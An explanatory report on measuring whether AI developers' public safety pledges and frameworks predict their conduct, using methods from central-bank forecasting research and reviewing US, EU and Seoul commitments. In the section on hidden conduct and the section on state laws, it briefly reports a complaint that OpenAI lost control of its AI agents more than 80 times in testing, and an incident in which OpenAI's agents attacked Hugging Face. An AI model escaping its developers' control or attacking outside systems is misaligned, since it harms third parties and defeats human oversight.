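# Quantitative methods for testing whether AI developers' public statements predict their actions

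## What does it mean to test a developer's words against its deeds?

AI developers, the companies that train large AI models such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often say publicly how they will act. They issue safety policies, sign pledges at government summits and describe what they would do if a model turned out to be dangerous. Testing those words against deeds means collecting dated statements and dated acts, then measuring how well an outsider could predict the acts from the statements. Economists have long done this with central banks, comparing what officials say about interest rates with what they later decide.

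A statement here is anything a developer says publicly, on a known date, about what it does, will do or would do under a stated condition. A deed is a dated act or omission that an outsider can record without relying on the statement being tested. Publishing a safety report is a deed, since anyone can see the document and its date, but the report's claim that staff spent weeks testing the model is a statement. A commitment is a statement that binds the developer to an act, unlike a forecast ("we expect to release in spring") or an aspiration ("we want AI to benefit everyone").

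### Four questions about one pledge

Suppose a developer pledges to publish a safety report with each major release. Over the next two years, it makes ten major releases and publishes the report on time for eight of them.

Compliance means whether the company kept its promise. It appears to have done so eight times in ten, but that figure depends on definitions and on what outsiders can see. Somebody has to decide whether an update to an existing model is a major release, and whether a two-page summary published three weeks late counts as a safety report. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on what the companies themselves had published, and gave a zero wherever their search found too little documentation. They acknowledge that a company may have kept a promise without publishing proof. This is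 hardly a problem for the safety-report pledge, which is itself a promise to publish, but it is a serious one for a pledge to guard against theft by insiders.

Whether a developer kept a pledge is a separate question from whether the pledge helped anyone forecast what the developer would do. If the developer had already published reports with eight of its ten previous releases, someone who had never heard of the pledge would have forecast just as well from that record. A developer can therefore keep a pledge that carries no information. A pledge can also be informative even when developers often break it. Suppose developers who pledge to publish reports do so with 60% of their releases, and those who don't pledge do so with 20%. The pledgers break their word four times in ten, but knowing who pledged is still very useful to a forecaster.

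Testing for causation means finding out whether the pledge changed the conduct. A developer with a large safety team may be more likely to sign a pledge and also more likely to publish, whether or not it signs. Statisticians call this selection, meaning that companies that make a promise may already differ from those that do not. A forecaster can still use the pledge to identify companies that are likely to publish, but a government deciding whether to ask for more pledges needs to know whether they change conduct. Wang and colleagues found that earlier signatories of the White House pledges tended to score higher, which could reflect either selection or an effect of the pledges. They recommend that companies, after signing, report what they did for each commitment, partly to show whether signing changed what they would have done anyway.

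Credibility is the extent to which customers, regulators and investors believe the pledge. A researcher would look for evidence of that belief in surveys, contracts or share prices. People may believe the pledge even when the company has no intention of publishing anything. Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that a speaker can make and abandon with little consequence. Listeners have reason to discount such talk but do not always do so, and a pledge that people wrongly believe can do harm. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action at a company that has changed nothing.

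### Base rates, benchmarks and out-of-sample tests

Testing whether statements predict actions requires a baseline for comparison. The simplest is the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs overall. If reports accompany 80% of major releases, a forecaster who always predicts a report will be right 80% of the time without reading any company statements. A method that analyses those statements and also scores 80% has not improved on the base rate.

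A stronger test starts with a benchmark model that predicts a developer's deeds from everything except its statements, including its record, whether the release is a new model or an update, what rivals have been doing, and whether a law requires the report. The researcher then adds the statements to the model and measures the gain in accuracy, which is the statements' incremental predictive power.

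One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a benchmark gives each of ten future releases an 80% chance of coming with a report. If eight reports appear, the score is (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10, or 0.16. Before two of the releases, however, the developer said the report would come later. A forecaster who reads this gives those two a 30% chance and the other eight 95%. If those two reports are late, the forecaster's score is (8 × 0.05² + 2 × 0.3²) / 10, or 0.02, so using the statements lowers the score by 0.14. But ten releases are a very small sample. If one of the two doubtful reports had appeared on time, the scores would have been 0.10 and 0.06, and the gain would have been only 0.04, less than a third as large.

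Small samples create another problem, because a model with many inputs, such as counts of hundreds of words, can fit a short history by chance. Researchers can guard against this with an out-of-sample test. They fit the model to one set of decisions, such as the releases of 2024 and 2025, and then, without changing it, score its forecasts for releases outside that set.

### Why central banks are the model

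Central banks are unusually well suited to this kind of test. The US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee holds eight scheduled meetings a year, on dates announced long in advance, and after each one it publishes a target range for a short-term interest rate. The committee and its members also communicate through statements, minutes, press conferences, forecasts and speeches, so a researcher can pair each batch of words with the decision that followed. The decision is an undisputed number, and it usually falls into one of three ranked categories: cut, hold or raise. Economists have a standard regression for such outcomes, the ordered probit.

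The meeting schedule matters as much as the interest rate itself, because a committee that meets and leaves the rate unchanged has still made a decision, which can be recorded with a date. Twenty years of scheduled meetings give 160 decisions by a single institution. Good benchmarks are also available, since inflation, unemployment and market prices all help to forecast interest rates without using officials' statements.

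### How AI developers differ

Hardly any of this carries over to AI developers. Most formal safety commitments by frontier developers, the companies building the most capable models, date from 2023 or later. A study cannot make up for this short history by adding more companies, because there are few of them. The White House pledges had only 16 signatories.

Developers also choose when to decide. A developer can delay a release until the report is finished, or describe a new model as an update and publish nothing, whereas a central bank cannot skip a meeting because its statement is not ready. The company in the example therefore has some control over the ten as well as the eight.

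Developers' deeds also come in many kinds. Wang and colleagues broke the White House pledges down into 30 yes-or-no indicators, including outside testing of models, watermarks for generated audio, and support for teaching students about AI. These deeds have no common unit, as interest rates have the percentage point, so a researcher must either choose weights to combine them or test each one separately, which shrinks the samples further.

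Much of a developer's conduct is hidden from outsiders, who can see a model's release but seldom the tests before it, the security around the model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine its output) or how the company uses the model internally. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is true, a count of such events based only on public records would be unreliable.

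Developers also speak to a mixed audience. Central bankers speak largely to shape expectations about policy, which works only if people believe them. A developer may use a single paragraph about safety to reassure customers, head off a regulator and attract investors. Even if the paragraph is true, its wording may reflect the audience's worries more closely than the company's plans, so a researcher who treats every sentence as a forecast of conduct will collect a lot of noisy data.

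### The White House and Seoul commitments

The first large set of pledges came in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. As Wang and colleagues set them out, the commitments cover:

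- testing models by attacking them, inside the company and with outsiders ("red-teaming")
- sharing information about risks with other companies and governments
- protecting unreleased model weights
- rewarding outsiders who find vulnerabilities
- marking AI-generated content
- reporting publicly on capabilities, limitations and safety
- researching risks to society
- using AI on society's greatest challenges

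The public-reporting commitment comes closest to the safety-report pledge, but it covered only some releases. The July text applied to models more powerful than any then on the market, and in September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signing company's own best model. A tester therefore has to decide which releases count before scoring them. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulation covering the same issues came into force. President Biden's executive order on AI was later rescinded, but the commitments were never formally undone. They have no penalties or monitoring.

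In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, with 16 companies as the first signatories. They included Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and China's Zhipu. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. That promise is easy to check because it involves one document and one deadline. The companies also agreed to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. An outsider can test this conditional promise only when the condition arises, and the company does most of the measuring that would show whether it has. Companies may also withhold details that would increase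 risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, and may change their approaches as long as they explain the changes in public.

### Frontier safety frameworks

The documents that the Seoul signatories promised are now called frontier safety frameworks. In these published policies, developers describe how they test their most capable models for severe risks and what they will do at set danger thresholds. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic the Responsible Scaling Policy and Google the Frontier Safety Framework. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025, and noted that most risk management measures remained voluntary. The frameworks contain the richest statements available to a tester, because many take the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y". However, the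 developers themselves define the thresholds, run the tests and judge the results. Gallagher criticises this arrangement in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written on behalf of the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks changes to these policies.

### Laws that require frameworks

California was the first US state to give the frameworks legal force. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, with an effective date of 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenues above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), these companies must publish a framework and comply with it. If they change it materially,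 they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Before or when they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarizes their assessments of catastrophic risk. For these companies, the pledge in the example has in effect become a legal duty. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

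According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 prescribes no particular standards for developers' disclosures and only requires them to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as relying on companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies power to check their claims. Companies send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, but the act exempts these summaries from public records requests. SB 53 also did not cover the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The state's lawsuit over that attack accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and breaking its own internal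 policies, but the complaint's caption cites older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act's framework and reporting duties closely follow California's. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, makes it a violation, among others, for a large developer to fail to comply with its own framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, so a court could end up ruling on whether a developer complied with its framework.

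Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, becoming the first state to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties start only in 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Congress could still override all three states' laws. A House draft would do so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and a Senate draft would also displace state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

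The European Union combines a binding law with a voluntary code. Its AI Act binds every provider of general-purpose models on the European market, and providers can show compliance by following the Code of Practice, published in July 2025. They may also show it by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission notes that the code's Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. About 26 companies were among the first to sign, and Meta refused, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for new general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and gains the same power over older models a year later.

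These laws complicate the choice of which statement to test. Gallagher reports that, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. A test of Anthropic's words has to specify which of the two documents it covers.

Laws also make some developer actions predictable without a pledge. A forecaster who knew only California law would expect a large developer to publish a safety report with a new model in 2026, so an earlier pledge to do so adds little to the forecast. To measure how much the pledge helps predict behavior, a researcher would have to look at releases from before 2026, developers the law doesn't cover, or promises that go further than the law requires.

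## How do economists test whether a central bank's words predict its decisions?

Before the 1990s, most central bankers thought they should say as little as possible about interest rates, and say it cryptically, according to *Does it pay to listen to the ECB President?* (de Haan and Sturm, 2009). They later decided that investors plan better when they can see a decision coming, and began to explain themselves in public. Rosa and Verga (2005), in *The importance of the wording of the ECB*, base a test on this openness: if a central bank is open about its plans, outsiders should be able to forecast its interest rates fairly well.

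Economists usually start with a benchmark model that forecasts each decision from economic data, then add a score for what officials said before the meeting. Most of the studies below cover the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) or the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for countries that use the euro.

### The Taylor rule as a benchmark

The benchmark is normally some version of the Taylor rule, a formula that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993 to describe how the Fed sets its rate. Jansen and de Haan (2006), in *Does ECB Communication Help in Predicting Its Interest Rate Decisions?*, give the original version:

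i = π + 0.5y + 0.5(π − 2) + 2

Here i is the central bank's interest rate, π is inflation and y is the output gap, the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds its target level. The formula gives a rate of 4% when inflation is 2% and output is on target, and 6% when inflation is 3% and output is 1% above target. An extra point of inflation raises the rate by 1.5 points, so borrowing becomes more expensive even after allowing for inflation.

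Taylor chose these numbers himself, but later researchers estimate them from a bank's past decisions and change the inputs to suit the bank. Jansen and de Haan added money supply growth, which the ECB watches closely. In *Do Federal Reserve Communications Help Predict Federal Funds Target Rate Decisions?*, Hayo and Neuenkirch (2009) replaced the output gap with a monthly survey of purchasing managers and measured inflation by what American households expected it to be. They also included the Fed's previous decision, because central banks often change rates in a series of small steps.

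The benchmark may use only data that a forecaster could have had at the time. Statistical offices publish figures late and then revise them, so today's figure for output in the spring of 2001 may be quite different from the one officials saw. Gerlach (2007), in *Interest Rate Setting by the ECB, 1999–2006*, worked out that headline inflation figures reach the ECB's rate-setting Governing Council a month late, and that an output gap based on industrial production arrives three months late.

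Revised data can distort the test in either direction. They may include information that nobody had at the time, which makes the benchmark forecast too accurate and the officials' words look useless. They may also omit the faulty early figures that officials were reacting to. The officials' remarks would then look like inside knowledge, even though a forecaster could have read the same figures in a newspaper. To avoid both errors, the test has to use the data available at the time. A test of AI developers would likewise exclude anything about a model that came to light only after the decision.

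### Scoring what officials say

The researcher next converts the words into numbers. Most studies use a three-point scale: +1 for a remark that points to a higher interest rate, −1 for a lower rate, and 0 for a neutral remark. Software now does some of this scoring, but the calculations that follow are much the same.

Jansen and de Haan searched the headlines of the Bloomberg news service from January 1999 to May 2002 and found 925 reports of comments by euro area central bankers. They gave separate scores to comments on interest rates, inflation, economic growth and the money supply. For example, they scored a comment +1 when Guy Quaden of Belgium's central bank said in September 1999 that the next move would probably be upwards, and −1 when Christian Noyer, the ECB's vice-president, said in January 2002 that there could be a case for a slight reduction.

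Hayo and Neuenkirch used 1,423 speeches and 148 congressional hearings by Fed officials, the Fed's post-meeting statements, and its twice-yearly reports. Many speeches do not mention interest rates, so the researchers also scored an optimistic view of the economy as +1, since the Fed tends to raise rates in good times to prevent overheating.

Officials usually speak many times between two meetings, but the test needs a single score for the whole interval. Hayo and Neuenkirch subtracted the number of −1s from the number of +1s and kept only the sign of the result. An interval with five speeches pointing up and two pointing down scored +1, as did one with eight up and none down. They argued that eight signals of a rise do not make a rise eight times as likely. Jansen and de Haan kept the size of the difference, but divided it by the number of comments and the number of days in the interval,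 so that frequent comments would not be mistaken for urgency. Both teams tried giving more weight to remarks made shortly before a meeting, but this did not improve their results.

Comments that are usually optimistic are of little use to a forecaster. In Jansen and de Haan's collection, three-quarters of the comments on economic growth were optimistic, and the growth comments bore hardly any relation to what the ECB did.

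### The ordered probit

An ordinary regression suits outcomes that can take any value, but central banks usually move rates in steps of a quarter or half a percentage point, and at many meetings they leave rates unchanged. The ordered probit instead assumes that each decision reflects an unobserved pressure to change rates. This pressure is the sum of a term x and a random number. The term x is the sum of the inputs (such as inflation or the speech score), each multiplied by its own coefficient. The random number represents everything the inputs miss, and is drawn from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

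The model also has two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. If the pressure is below τ₁ the bank cuts, if it is above τ₂ the bank raises, and if it is in between the bank leaves the rate alone. The probabilities are therefore:

- Pr(cut) = Φ(τ₁ − x)
- Pr(no change) = Φ(τ₂ − x) − Φ(τ₁ − x)
- Pr(rise) = 1 − Φ(τ₂ − x)

Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal random number is less than a, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%. A computer searches for the coefficients and thresholds that make the bank's actual decisions most probable, a procedure called maximum likelihood.

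The model can have more than two thresholds. Gerlach used four to separate quarter-point moves from half-point ones, and found that the finer categories made the ECB's moves harder to predict. His five-category model identified 9 of 18 rate changes, while a three-category version identified 13.

### A worked example

Hayo and Neuenkirch's "words-only" model has three inputs, each scored −1, 0 or +1. One is an action rather than words: the Fed's last decision, which has a coefficient of 1.80. The other two are the statement the Fed issued after that decision, with a coefficient of 2.84, and the balance of officials' remarks since then, mostly speeches, with a coefficient of 1.91. The model's lower threshold is −2.21 and its upper threshold is 5.38.

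Suppose the Fed raised its rate at the last meeting, and its statement and later speeches both pointed to another rise. All three inputs are +1, so x = 1.80 + 2.84 + 1.91 = 6.55. The probability of another rise is 1 − Φ(5.38 − 6.55), or 1 − Φ(−1.17), which is about 88%.

If the speeches had been neutral, x would be 4.64 and the probability of a rise would be 1 − Φ(0.74), or about 23%. The most likely outcome would then be no change rather than a rise.

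| Speeches since the last meeting | x | Cut | No change | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point to a rise (+1) | 6.55 | 0% | 12% | 88% |
| Neutral (0) | 4.64 | 0% | 77% | 23% |
| Point to a cut (−1) | 2.73 | 0% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

The same speeches matter much less in other circumstances. If the Fed left its rate unchanged last time and issued a neutral statement, speeches that point to a rise lift the probability of one to only about 0.03%, whereas speeches that point to a cut make a cut 38% likely. This difference fits the speech scores, in which Hayo and Neuenkirch saw that officials often spoke optimistically about the economy when the rate was not about to change, but that most speeches signalled a cut only when one was imminent. The model estimates from past decisions how much weight to give each kind of remark.

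### The ECB's first years

Jansen and de Haan's sample contains 75 ECB decisions. The bank changed its rate in only 12 of them, with seven increases and five cuts. Someone who ignored the bank's statements and always predicted "no change" would therefore have been right 63 times, or 84% of the time.

Over the whole period, officials' words were related to the bank's decisions. In a model with comments on inflation, growth and the money supply, the inflation comments were statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning that so strong a link would arise by chance less than one time in 20. When the researchers added comments on interest rates, only those were significant, at the looser 10% level. The best model based on words also fitted past decisions better than the best one based on economic data, scoring 0.20 compared with 0.14 on a scale where 0 means no better than knowing the base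 rates and 1 means perfect.

This advantage disappeared out of sample. Jansen and de Haan fitted each model to the first 25 decisions and forecast the 26th, then refitted it to the first 26 and forecast the 27th, and so on. That gave them 50 forecasts, including ten for meetings at which the rate changed. No model gave any of those ten changes a probability as high as 50%. The highest was 34%, which both word-based models gave to the rise of April 2000. A word-based model gave the best forecast for five of the ten changes and the worst for the other five. Always predicting "no change" would have been right 40 times in 50 and, unlike the word-based models, would have raised no false alarms.

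Jansen and de Haan conclude that officials' comments held little additional information. Their comparison does not quite show this, because none of their models combined comments with economic data. They found that comments predicted decisions no better than the data did, but two models can be equally accurate while using different information. Measuring the incremental predictive power of comments would require a model containing both. *Is a word to the wise indeed enough?*, an earlier version of their paper, gives a better reason to expect only a small gain from adding comments. It reports that the comments mainly reflected recent economic figures, which a forecaster could look up.

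### The Federal Reserve from 1998 to 2006

Hayo and Neuenkirch also had 75 decisions, but their task was different because the Fed changed its rate far more often than the ECB. In *Activism and alertness in monetary policy* (2006), Jean-Claude Trichet, then president of the ECB, counted 18 changes in the ECB's rate since the start of 1999 and 35 in the Fed's. Hayo and Neuenkirch's slightly longer sample includes 39 changes, so always predicting "no change" would have been right less than half the time.

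They compared a model based on economic data, the words-only model and a joint model that used both the data and the words. All three also used the Fed's previous decision. For the out-of-sample test, they fitted the models to the 43 decisions from 1998 to 2002 and forecast the 32 decisions from 2003 to 2006, once with refitting after every meeting and once without.

| Correct predictions | Economic data | Words only | Both |
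|---|---|---|---|
| All 75 decisions, in sample | 59 | 65 | 64 |
| 32 later decisions, with refitting | 23 | 30 | 25 |
| 32 later decisions, without refitting | 20 | 30 | 23 |

Incremental predictive power is the difference between the first and last columns, rather than the high score of 30 out of 32. Adding words to the economic data gained five correct predictions in sample, two out of sample when the model was refitted, and three out of sample when it wasn't. These are modest gains on small numbers. Counting correct predictions hides some of the improvement, since a forecast that goes from 55% to 95% for the right outcome counts as correct both times. The likelihoods that Hayo and Neuenkirch report imply that the typical probability (the geometric mean) assigned to the Fed's actual decision was about 61% with economic data alone and 75% with both. However, that comparison is in sample,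 where extra inputs always help.

The joint model did worse out of sample than the words-only model, although it had more information, apparently because the relationship between economic data and decisions changed. Tests rejected constant coefficients after 2002 for the data-based model, but not for the words-only model. A benchmark fitted to one period can predict poorly in a later one, and words will then seem more valuable than they would beside a good benchmark.

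A much simpler benchmark is to predict that the Fed will repeat its last decision. From 2003 to 2006 its decisions came in long runs. It left its rate alone apart from one cut in June 2003, then raised it at 17 meetings in a row from June 2004, and stopped in August 2006. Predicting a repeat each time would have been wrong at the cut, the meeting after it, the first rise and the August 2006 pause. That makes 28 correct out of 32, five more than the model based on economic data and only two fewer than the words-only model. The words-only model's two errors were the first rise and the August 2006 pause, the decisions a forecaster would most like to know in advance.

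Hayo and Neuenkirch also checked which types of communication helped predict decisions. Speeches by the Fed's governors in Washington and by the presidents of its regional banks were about equally informative. Congressional hearings and the twice-yearly reports added nothing significant, perhaps because there were so few. Only 19 intervals had a nonzero score for hearings, and only 17 had one for reports. When they replaced their own scores with scores based on news agency coverage of Fed communication, the effect was no longer significant. They take this as a warning against relying on journalists' summaries, although the test covered only 43 decisions and the models using the two sets of scores fitted them almost equally well.

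### Why the studies disagree

Studies disagree partly because some test whether a central bank's words predict its decisions better than a benchmark does, while others test whether adding the words improves the benchmark. Heinemann and Ullrich (2005), in *Does it Pay to Watch Central Bankers' Lips?*, ran both tests on the same ECB material and got opposite answers. A model based only on their measure of the bank's wording did worse than the Taylor rule, but adding the measure to the Taylor rule improved it. Both results held out of sample. Verga and Rosa (2007), in *On the consistency and effectiveness of central bank communication*, likewise found that the ECB's words complemented economic data and did not substitute for them. Studies that add words to a benchmark mostly find a gain, though often a small one, so they agree more than the headline results suggest.

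The results also depend on the period studied. Jansen and de Haan studied the ECB when it was new and still learning how to talk to investors. By 2005 Trichet had developed a code for signalling rate rises. The magazine Euromoney reported that he regularly gave these signals one, two or even three months ahead, and that investors clearly understood them. The ECB then raised its rate in six equal steps between December 2005 and December 2006. The ECB's words are bound to look more useful for predicting its decisions in a sample that includes those years.

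Even estimates of what the ECB responds to depend on the period studied. In *Interest Rate Setting by the ECB* (Gerlach, 2004), a draft with data to mid-2004, the bank appeared to respond to inflation. In the published version, which used data to June 2006, Gerlach found no such response. To explain why, he scored how worried the Governing Council seemed about inflation, growth and the money supply in the editorials of the ECB's monthly bulletin. He concluded that the Council had treated rises in inflation as temporary and so had not reacted to them. This method helps to interpret past decisions, but it does not test whether words predict them.

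Studies also draw on different texts. Jansen and de Haan used journalists' reports of remarks by dozens of officials. Heinemann and Ullrich, and Rosa and Verga, used the statement that the ECB's president reads at the press conference after a meeting. The Governing Council agrees on every word of that statement. Jansen and de Haan suggest that the choice of text may explain why their study found less predictive power than Rosa and Verga's. A text agreed by the whole committee is plausibly a better guide to its next vote than one member's interview.

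Researchers can also score the same text differently, which can change whether it appears to help predict decisions. Sturm and de Haan (2009), in *Does Central Bank Communication really Lead to better Forecasts of Policy Decisions?*, compared five teams' scores for the president's statements. Over the period all five sets covered, the correlations between pairs ranged from 0.28 to 0.88, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Four of the five sets significantly improved a Taylor rule model, one of them only at the 10% level. The fifth, which counted only forward-looking remarks about inflation risks, improved the model only when the researchers used the score from the previous statement.

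The choice of benchmark may matter most, because officials' words can easily predict decisions better than a bad benchmark does. Gerlach found that the ECB's editorials never mentioned the output gap but often discussed surveys of business and consumer confidence. When he replaced the output gap with survey-based measures, his models fitted the bank's decisions noticeably better. In a study that kept the output gap, officials' words could seem to add information that was already in a public survey.

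Sturm and de Haan chose a benchmark that would be hard to beat. They used professional economists' forecasts of inflation and growth from a survey published after the ECB's statement, so the economists could already have learned from it. They then added the interest rate on one-month loans between banks, which reflects what traders expect the ECB to do. Most of the word scores remained statistically significant. In principle, market prices should already reflect anything useful in a public statement, so this result means either that traders missed something or that the one-month rate is an imperfect measure of their expectations.

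Sturm and de Haan also tested 30 decisions out of sample, from 2005 onwards, using the three sets of scores that covered those years. They judged the forecasts by a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors for all three outcomes and runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). This version ignores the order of the outcomes. If the bank raises its rate, a forecast of 40% for a rise and 60% for no change scores 0.72, the same as a forecast of 40% for a rise and 60% for a cut, although the second is further from the truth. They therefore also used the ranked probability score, which works with cumulative probabilities and gives these two forecasts 0.36 and 0.72. By both measures, adding the scores of the bank's words generally improved the forecasts, except for the forward-looking scores from the latest statement. But 2005 to 2007 was the period of Trichet's code, when the ECB's statements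 were especially easy to interpret.

*Dovish Coos or Hawkish Screech?* (Bernoth, 2025) covers a much longer period, from May 2003 to July 2025. Bernoth used a language model to classify about 13,000 sentences from the ECB's official statements. She left out October 2014 to July 2021, when the bank's main rate was near zero and had little room to fall. She used an ordered logit, which works like an ordered probit but with a slightly different bell curve. The tone of a statement was significantly related to decisions at each of the next three meetings, after controlling for inflation, the current interest rate, financial stress and geopolitical risk.

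The practical gain was smaller. Adding the tone of the statements improved the Brier score for all three meetings, but significantly so only for the second meeting ahead (at the 5% level) and the third (at the 10% level). It did not significantly improve the prediction of the most likely outcome for any of them. Tone typically shifted the forecast probabilities in the right direction, but not enough to change which outcome was most likely. Because the ECB rarely changed its rate, Bernoth tested the forecasts on the same data used to fit the model, so even these gains may be overstated.

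### Tests based on market prices

Another group of studies looks at how investors react to what a central bank says. Investors trade contracts whose value depends on future interest rates, so a jump in the price just after an announcement shows how far it changed their expectations. Handlan (2020), in *Text Shocks and Monetary Surprises*, explains the method for federal funds futures, contracts that pay out according to the average of the Fed's rate over a calendar month. Just before a meeting on day d of a month with m days, the price of that month's contract should be:

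price = 100 − [(d/m) × r₀ + ((m − d)/m) × E(r₁)]

Here r₀ is the rate before the meeting and E(r₁) is the rate that traders expect after it. Since r₀ is known, any change in the price when the Fed makes its announcement must come from the second term. Rearranging gives the surprise:

surprise = −(change in price) × m/(m − d)

Suppose the rate is 4%, the Fed meets on the 10th of a 30-day month, and traders expect no change. The contract trades at 96. If the Fed raises the rate to 4.25%, the month's average rate will be about 4.17%, so the price falls to about 95.83. Multiplying the fall of 0.167 by 30/20 gives a surprise of 0.25 percentage points, the full size of the rise. If traders had expected a rate of 4.20%, the surprise would have been only 0.05 percentage points.

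Researchers measure the price over a short window so that other news does not affect it. Handlan's window runs from 10 minutes before the Fed's statement to 20 minutes after it. She also excludes unscheduled meetings, because traders would react to the fact that a meeting was held as well as to the statement's wording.

In 2001, Kenneth Kuttner used these futures to separate the surprising part of a rate decision from the part investors had expected. Refet Gürkaynak, Brian Sack and Eric Swanson then extended the method to the Fed's words, using contracts for later months, which reflect what traders expect of future meetings. If the Fed leaves its rate unchanged, as everyone expected, the current month's contract should barely move. If a contract for four months ahead falls by 0.15 at the same moment, traders have raised their forecast of that month's rate by about 0.15 percentage points,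 probably because of the statement. The three economists found that the Fed's statements moved asset prices beyond the effect of the accompanying rate decisions.

Handlan tied this effect more closely to the text by training a neural network, a computer model that learns patterns from examples, to predict the price changes from the wording of Fed statements issued between 1999 and 2019. Wording accounted for four times as much of the variation in futures prices as announced rate changes did.

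A Fed statement can move prices because it reveals the Fed's plans for interest rates, or because it reveals that the Fed thinks the economy is stronger than investors had supposed. To separate these effects, Handlan used draft statements that the committee considered but did not issue, which the Fed releases after five years. All the drafts for a meeting describe the same economy, but they can differ in what they signal about policy. Handlan subtracted the average predicted effect of the drafts from the predicted effect of the published statement to estimate the policy signal's effect on prices.

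These studies measure credibility. Rosa and Verga (2005), in *Is ECB communication effective?*, found that market expectations reacted to the ECB's press conferences, and concluded that the public understood and believed the bank's signals. But the public's belief is not evidence that the bank followed through. If a statement hints at a rate rise in the spring, futures prices will move within minutes, and by the same amount whether the bank later raises, holds or cuts its rate.

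A central bank that always does what it says may barely move market prices on the day it decides, because investors already expected the decision. Its statements may also have little effect on prices if they only confirm what investors had worked out from economic data. To find out whether the bank kept its word, a researcher has to compare its statements with its decisions at later meetings.

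## How is a statement turned into data?

Economists who study central banks can reduce most remarks to +1, 0 or −1, because nearly all those remarks relate to one interest rate. AI developers promise many different things, often with conditions, so a researcher also has to record what the company said it would do and by when. People can do this by reading the statements, or computers can count words, group them into topics, learn from labelled examples or follow written instructions.

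### Hand coding

In hand coding, people read each passage and give it a label, such as "commitment" or "forecast", using a codebook of written definitions and examples. Human readers can follow a cross-reference, or notice that an exception on page 12 cancels a promise on page 3.

Coding statements is slow. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reviewed just over 100 pages of company policies and wrote more than 100,000 words to explain their scores and suggest improvements. Coders also get tired, and their standards can drift between the first document and the last. Hindsight is a bigger danger when testing statements against actions, because a coder who knows that a company dropped a promise may decide that the promise was always vague. Coders should therefore finish coding before they see any record of what the companies did.

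### Agreement between coders

If two people label the same passages separately and often disagree, the data depend too much on who labeled them. Agreement can be measured as the percentage of passages they label the same way, but that percentage can be high by chance.

Suppose two coders sort 100 sentences from a safety framework into commitments and non-commitments. Each marks ten sentences as commitments, but only five sentences are marked by both. They agree on those five and on 85 non-commitments, so their agreement is 90%. If each had marked ten sentences at random, they would still agree on about 82%, because 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82.

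Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each coder uses each label. Kappa is 1 when the coders agree perfectly and 0 when they do no better than chance. In the example, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each coder had marked half the sentences as commitments, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

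The lower figure fairly describes the first case, since each coder missed half of the commitments the other found. Commitments are usually a small share of what a company publishes, so this problem will come up often. For ranked labels, such as −1, 0 and +1, researchers can use a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Two coders with the same mistaken definition can agree perfectly, so a high kappa shows only that coders are consistent.

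### Word lists

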